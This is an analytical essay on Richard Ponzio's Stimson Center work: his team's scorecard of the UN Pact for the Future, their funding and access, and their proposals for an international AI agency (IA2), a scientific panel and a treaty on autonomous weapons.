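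The team's main positive finding, that more than half of the indicators show some progress, is less secure because some of their published examples don't follow their own rules. They set a target of 100 for an index of world food prices, but rated its rise from 124.6 to 125.3 as minimal progress. They gave the same rating to an indicator for new General Assembly proposals to curb the veto, although the Assembly had adopted none. They also counted it as minimal progress that the Peacebuilding Commission supported ten countries and regions in 2023 and engaged seven countries in 2025.

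Another rating is calculated correctly but uses a strange measure. The number of times the Assembly had used Liechtenstein's procedure rose from 17 to 18, an increase of just over 5 percent, which earned the top rating. This number is a running total, so it can never fall. It grows when a permanent member blocks the Security Council, which means that more deadlock counts as progress.

These are a handful of cases out of 452, and the rest may be sound. But the two positive categories hold only 252 indicators, so if 26 of them belonged elsewhere, the positive share would fall to exactly half.

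Even a perfect scorecard could not show what the Pact itself had achieved. Internet use in rural areas rose from 48 to 58 percent between 2024 and 2025, which Ponzio and his colleagues count as noteworthy progress. But phone companies and national governments were extending their networks anyway, and nobody knows what the figure would have been without the Pact. Similarly, foreign aid fell by 23.1 percent over the same period, but it might have fallen just as far, or further, without the summit.

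The link is easier to trace where the Pact contains a specific request to one person. In it, member states asked the Secretary-General to appoint experts to find measures of progress beyond gross domestic product. He appointed them in May 2025, and they reported a year later. But he had proposed such a group before the summit, so the Pact probably gave an existing idea a mandate and a date.

Ponzio and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, admitting that their peacebuilding figures, some of which come from a global index of safety, don't directly measure the commission's work. Yet they also conclude that the Pact demonstrates the "continued momentum and relevance" of international cooperation, which is more than the data can support. They also have a stake in the results, because they campaigned for an ambitious Pact and one stated purpose of the monitoring is to build momentum by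 celebrating progress. The scorecard would be more credible if an outside body checked even a sample of the ratings.

### Funding and influence

Qatar, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund (an American charity) and the Global Challenges Foundation (a Swedish charity that works on catastrophic risks) paid for the 2026 report. All three funders are also partners. Qatar's Doha Forum co-publishes the September report. The Global Challenges Foundation and GGIN convened an online roundtable in September 2024 on following up the Summit of the Future. In November 2025, the network held a retreat for diplomats at the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's conference center outside New York.

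Qatar has made mediation central to its foreign policy, and the 2026 report recommends that the UN make peacemaking its highest priority. This overlap is weak evidence that the money shaped the advice, because Ponzio was already writing in favor of UN peacebuilding in 2007, twelve years before Stimson's first joint report with the Doha Forum. These donors more likely support him because he already agrees with them.

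His projects have had access to the UN. Jan Eliasson, then its Deputy Secretary-General, opened the New York launch of the 2015 report in the Trusteeship Council Chamber, according to the Stimson Center's *NY, DC & Berlin launches of the Commission Report*. The news agency Inter Press Service covered it in *U.N. Panel Lays Out Vision of “Just Security”* (2015). Ten years later, the missions of 16 countries and the European Union co-sponsored a meeting of ambassadors on GGIN's plans for carrying out the Pact. The co-sponsors included Germany and Namibia, which had led the negotiations on the Pact's text.

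Access is easier to document than influence, and most of this evidence comes from Stimson itself. A resemblance between a Stimson proposal and a UN text would prove little, because UN officials, governments and other think tanks often promoted similar reforms at the same time. Better evidence would be a negotiator crediting the team with a passage, or successive drafts showing its wording added after a meeting. Such evidence is unlikely for the proposed Peacebuilding Council, since governments kept the old commission in both 2024 and 2025.

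## How did he come to work on AI, and what does he propose?

Ponzio came to AI through UN reform and cybersecurity. In 2015 the Albright-Gambari Commission, which he helped run, counted cyberattacks among the threats that existing institutions were failing to handle. AI became a main subject of his work in 2023. That June, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, suggested a UN office for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Security Council held its first debate on AI in July. In September, Ponzio, Nudhara Yusuf, Freddie Mallinson and Mohammed Shahrukh made AI and digital technology one of the two themes of the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2023*, alongside peacebuilding.

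Earlier diplomacy on cyberspace set a discouraging precedent. Between 2004 and 2021 the UN convened six groups of government experts. They agreed that existing international law applies online and wrote eleven nonbinding norms for responsible behavior. Regional treaties in Europe and Africa covered only some countries. Ponzio and his co-authors wanted governments to agree on a common approach to AI before national rules diverged further. The United States was then relying on voluntary guidelines, while the European Union was preparing a law. China required companies to register generative AI products and pass a security review before release.

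### The "alignment problem" and three principles

AI researchers use "alignment problem" to mean the difficulty of making a system pursue the goals its makers intend. In the Stimson Center's 2023 report, Ponzio and his co-authors use the phrase differently. They first apply it to a mismatch between technology and human values, which they fear could ruin the world's shared pool of information if countries don't regulate consistently. Later in the report, they equate it with "common market failures" in the industry.

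A market failure of this kind occurs when a company profits from releasing a product early while other people bear the damage if it goes wrong. Rules and audits can make the company more careful, but they do not solve the researchers' problem, because a company that follows every rule may still be unable to tell what goals its system has learned.

Ponzio and his co-authors warn that a handful of organizations are trying to build general, autonomous systems whose failures could be as severe as human extinction. But they say they do not go deeply into how to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. This is a serious gap because the extreme risks they describe would most likely come from such models.

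They propose three principles for any set of rules, after comparing eleven existing lists from bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries:

- **Safety** covers accidents, deliberate misuse and the dangers of autonomous systems. They think licensing and legal liability, which already help keep airplanes safe, could deal with many of the ordinary accidents.
- **Sustainability** refers mainly to the rules themselves. They should adapt as the technology changes, and they should survive rivalry between the United States and China.
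- **Inclusion** means that countries exposed to the risks of AI should also share its benefits and help make decisions. It also requires companies to disclose their products' risks and safeguards.

Few governments would object to any of these principles, and all 193 UN members had already adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. It was harder to decide who would check that anyone followed them.

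### An agency modeled on the IAEA

Their answer was an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, or IA2. They thought a small UN office would lack the capacity and authority for the work. IA2 would:

1. raise money and attention for global efforts to regulate AI;
2. offer ideas to the General Assembly and the Security Council on AI and digital technology;
3. monitor companies' safeguards and report on whether they comply with international rules as these develop;
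4. help governments and regional bodies work together on using AI for development;
5. connect the many initiatives on AI governance so that they can learn from one another.

Under this plan, governments would first agree on principles and safeguards, such as testing models for risks before release and watermarking their output. A company about to release a model for use in many countries would then disclose its tests, and IA2 would compare them with the safeguards and report its findings. A separate expert panel would answer technical questions.

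It is unclear what would happen after a bad report. Ponzio and his co-authors want AI that does not comply with human rights law to be banned or suspended until it has adequate safeguards. Yet none of IA2's five functions gives it the power to impose either measure, or even to enter a company's premises. The IAEA depends heavily on its inspectors' access to nuclear sites, which governments grant by treaty.

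They acknowledge that the comparison with nuclear material is imperfect. Nuclear material gives off radiation, and the IAEA can put sensors and cameras in the buildings that hold it. If someone blocks the equipment, the agency usually finds out. AI has no clear physical marker, so a project that broke the rules would be much harder to notice. Even when inspectors can see a system's inputs and outputs, they may not understand how it got from one to the other. The IAEA also has a clear mandate to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but people disagree about whether anyone should limit the spread of AI.

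These are good reasons to doubt that an agency built like the IAEA could do the same job. Ponzio and his co-authors treat them mainly as reasons to give IA2 more expertise. They proposed an Intergovernmental Cyber and AI Panel, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Its members would include people from the industry and leading scientists, including some who had warned about AI. They would write long assessments and answer governments' questions quickly.

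Including the industry makes sense because companies know things about their models that nobody else does. It also creates a conflict of interest, since they would help write the assessments their regulators rely on.

### Autonomous weapons and "digital advocates"

Ponzio and his co-authors wanted a separate treaty on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets with varying amounts of human control. In some systems, a person must approve each target. In others, the machine selects the target, but a person can stop it. The most worrying systems act with no human involvement. At a minimum, the treaty would ban these fully autonomous systems from controlling nuclear weapons, because a mistaken attack could start a nuclear war before anyone had time to intervene.

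Their most original idea is the "digital advocate", software built into every autonomous weapon and programmed with the rules of war. If a drone lost contact with its operators, the advocate would make it follow those rules, for example by calling off a strike if an ambulance pulled up beside the target. If the drone was still in contact, the advocate would warn the operators when an order was probably illegal. Governments would be reluctant to show rivals their weapons' source code, but Ponzio and his co-authors hoped they would share the advocate's code, which could build some trust.

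This is difficult because the rules of war require judgment. A commander has to weigh an attack's likely harm to civilians against its military value, and lawyers often disagree about the result. An enemy could also use the shared code to learn how to trigger the advocate and stop a lawful attack. A rival could not easily confirm that the weapon was running the published software. The idea seems more promising as a warning system for human operators than as a substitute for them.

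A year later, Ponzio returned to the treaty with a partly new team of Yusuf, Natika Kantaria and Henrietta Skareng in the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2024*. Their section on the treaty leaves out digital advocates and puts more weight on keeping humans in control. They suggested negotiating through the General Assembly and building on government experts' talks under an existing weapons convention. They also wanted an advisory board of lawyers, military ethicists, technical experts and religious leaders.

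Governments were already weakening their commitments on military AI in the Pact for the Future, which the UN was then negotiating. An early draft committed countries to develop rules through a multilateral process. By the third revision, they would only "identify and address" the risks.

On October 2, 2024, about ten days after governments adopted the Pact, Ponzio told the Brazilian news site Correio Sabiá that autonomous technology "could change the nature of war". He said it "could become terrifying very quickly" if applied to weapons of mass destruction (*AI raises concerns for its potential to change the 'nature of warfare'*).

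A binding treaty had looked distant from the start. In May 2023, talks among government experts produced a report that did not aim for binding rules, and campaign groups called it "hollow". In July, Guterres called for governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, but their answers were noncommittal. More than thirty countries wanted a comprehensive ban, according to the Stimson Center's 2023 report, while several others, mostly rich ones, preferred non-binding measures. The United States, Russia and China had all objected to binding weapons treaties before.

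Ponzio and his co-authors thought a ban limited to nuclear weapons would be easier to win than a full one. They also expected pressure from most countries to move the large powers over time, and cited the cluster munitions treaty, which had partly changed how countries fight. But such pressure works slowly, and by their own account rival militaries were already racing to adopt autonomous weapons.

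### How IA2 changed in 2024

In 2024, Ponzio and his co-authors proposed that IA2 work alongside other bodies. A scientific panel would study AI, and IA2 would use its findings to make policy and monitor companies. A new Frontier AI Collaborative would help poorer countries obtain the technology.

Drafts of the Global Digital Compact, the Pact's annex on digital cooperation, already included an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but left the details to later negotiations in the General Assembly. Ponzio and his co-authors wanted the dialogue to consider making the panel a subsidiary of IA2, which would also provide its staff support. Ponzio repeated the idea in an August 2025 article.

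They reasoned that scientific advice has more effect when an institution is ready to act on it. That is plausible, but the arrangement could weaken the panel's independence. Scientists who depend on an agency for support may hesitate to report that its monitoring is failing. The IPCC, their original model, does not belong to a climate regulator. Tying the panel to an agency also carried a practical risk, because governments were close to creating the panel but had not agreed to create the agency.

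Advanced AI is expensive, and patents and other legal rights can keep it out of reach. The Frontier AI Collaborative would pool money from governments and aid programs to buy or develop AI systems and distribute them. Its models include Gavi, which helps poor countries get vaccines. A health ministry that wanted a diagnostic tool in a local language could ask the collaborative to arrange access to a leading developer's AI and find a local company to adapt it.

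This makes inclusion more concrete than it was in 2023. But IA2 would support the collaborative while monitoring companies that might supply it, so the agency could have a reason to be lenient with a developer whose products it needed. The IAEA has a similar tension because it both promotes and inspects peaceful nuclear technology.

The revised IA2 would also keep a registry of AI chips and monitor computing power. This is the best answer in either report to the problem of detection, because chips are physical objects and training an advanced model takes many of them. A registry could show that someone had bought enough chips for a large project, but not what they were doing with them, and it would omit undeclared chips. The description of IA2 in the Stimson Center's 2024 report does not explain who would have to register chips or how anyone would check.

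IA2's proposed duties had also grown to include working with the World Trade Organization and the G20, expanding access to AI and helping countries fight disinformation. In the same report, Ponzio and his co-authors complain that international organizations tend to add functions and rarely give up old ones.

### One agency or several?

The policy analyst Ryan Nabil has argued against a single broad agency, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, has published a case for several overlapping bodies.

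There is a good argument for dividing the work. Regulating a faulty medical tool, an autonomous drone and a chatbot that spreads false information takes different kinds of expertise, and health, arms control and telecommunications bodies already have some of it. A single agency would have to recruit its own experts or rely on theirs, and a mistake in its rules could affect every use of AI.

In the 2023 report, Ponzio and his co-authors warned that when several forums cover the same subject, powerful countries can choose the least demanding one. Smaller countries may also struggle to send qualified people to every meeting.

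IA2 is partly compatible with the critics' approach, because much of its work would be coordinating other bodies. A modest coordinator could help several specialized organizations share information. But if IA2 only coordinates, the comparison with the IAEA is misleading, since inspection sets the IAEA apart. If IA2 is meant to inspect, Ponzio still has to explain what powers it would have and why the countries with the most advanced AI would accept them.

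In the 2024 interview, he defended the agency mainly on grounds of fairness. Citing a UN advisory body, he said that 118 countries took part in none of the seven main international forums on AI, while seven countries dominated them. He called the Global Digital Compact a first step, but "merely a non-binding principles pact". He told Correio Sabiá that governments should now build serious, inclusive institutions and "avoid the mistakes we made when we established the Security Council in 1945", or they might need decades to undo their decisions.

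He is right that early decisions about membership can be hard to reverse. The Security Council still has the same five permanent members. But the great powers would not have joined the UN without a veto. IA2 would face a similar choice. Its rules on advanced AI would have little effect without the few countries that build it, and those countries may refuse to join an agency where the others can outvote them. Even the IAEA reserves board seats for members with the most advanced nuclear technology. The descriptions of IA2 in the two reports do not include voting rules.

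A vote in IA2 would not give poorer countries the technology, either. Global investment in new data center projects reached $125 billion in 2025, according to Ponzio and colleagues, and the developing countries among the ten largest hosts attracted only $30 billion of it. The Frontier AI Collaborative might do more about this than a vote would.

The interviewer also mentioned the fear that a strong international body could stifle innovation. Ponzio replied that these technologies have immense capabilities if people monitor them well and put them to good use. He added that nobody could stop certain countries and companies from developing them. He compared AI to globalization, which he thinks governments should manage rather than try to avoid.

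This is a better reply to people who want to stop AI than to those who worry about regulation. Someone can agree that AI has great benefits and still think that slow approvals or badly written rules would delay them. The mild version of IA2, which mostly collects and reports information, would probably do little harm to innovation, but it would also have less power to stop a dangerous project. Ponzio conceded that there was no global consensus on what kind of regulation to adopt and that discussions were at an early stage.

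### What the UN has created

The UN has since adopted the parts of the plan that require the least from governments. In 2026 Guterres appointed 40 people to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel was due to report in Geneva that July, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to meet there the same month and again in New York in May 2027. The UN also has an Office of Digital and Emerging Technologies, which organizes events and helps countries cooperate but does not carry out inspections.

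The panel resembles the one that Ponzio and his co-authors proposed in 2023. They say that members of a civil society coalition on AI contributed to the consultations on it, which is evidence that the members took part but not that they changed the panel's design. The IPCC was an obvious model for anyone who wanted scientists to advise governments on AI.

Ponzio's team seems unsure how much the appointments matter. Their scorecard of the Pact rates the appointments as "minimal progress", but its summary lists them among the year's notable advances. The lower rating is safer until the panel's work changes what a government or company does.

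IA2 has meanwhile become much less prominent. It is missing from the 2026 report's list of abbreviations and from its recommendations on technology and human rights, where a reader might expect it. Ponzio may not have given it up, since the report is mainly about peace and security and concentrates on promises that governments have already made.

Its criticism of AI governance is much the same as in 2023. Ponzio and colleagues write that voluntary guidelines and fragmented rules have fallen short, and they still want standards that apply everywhere. For now, they ask governments to require human rights assessments of new technologies such as AI and biometric systems. They also want the UN to bring more companies into the Global Dialogue and to include ways of assessing human rights in its 2028 review of the Global Digital Compact.

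Governments could start on these measures without waiting for a new agency. Eighty countries have used a UNESCO method to assess how ready they are to govern AI, up from 60 in 2024. But that method examines a country's laws, skills and infrastructure, not whether a company's newest model is safe. The human rights assessments would leave each government to judge the companies under its jurisdiction, including those it most wants to succeed.
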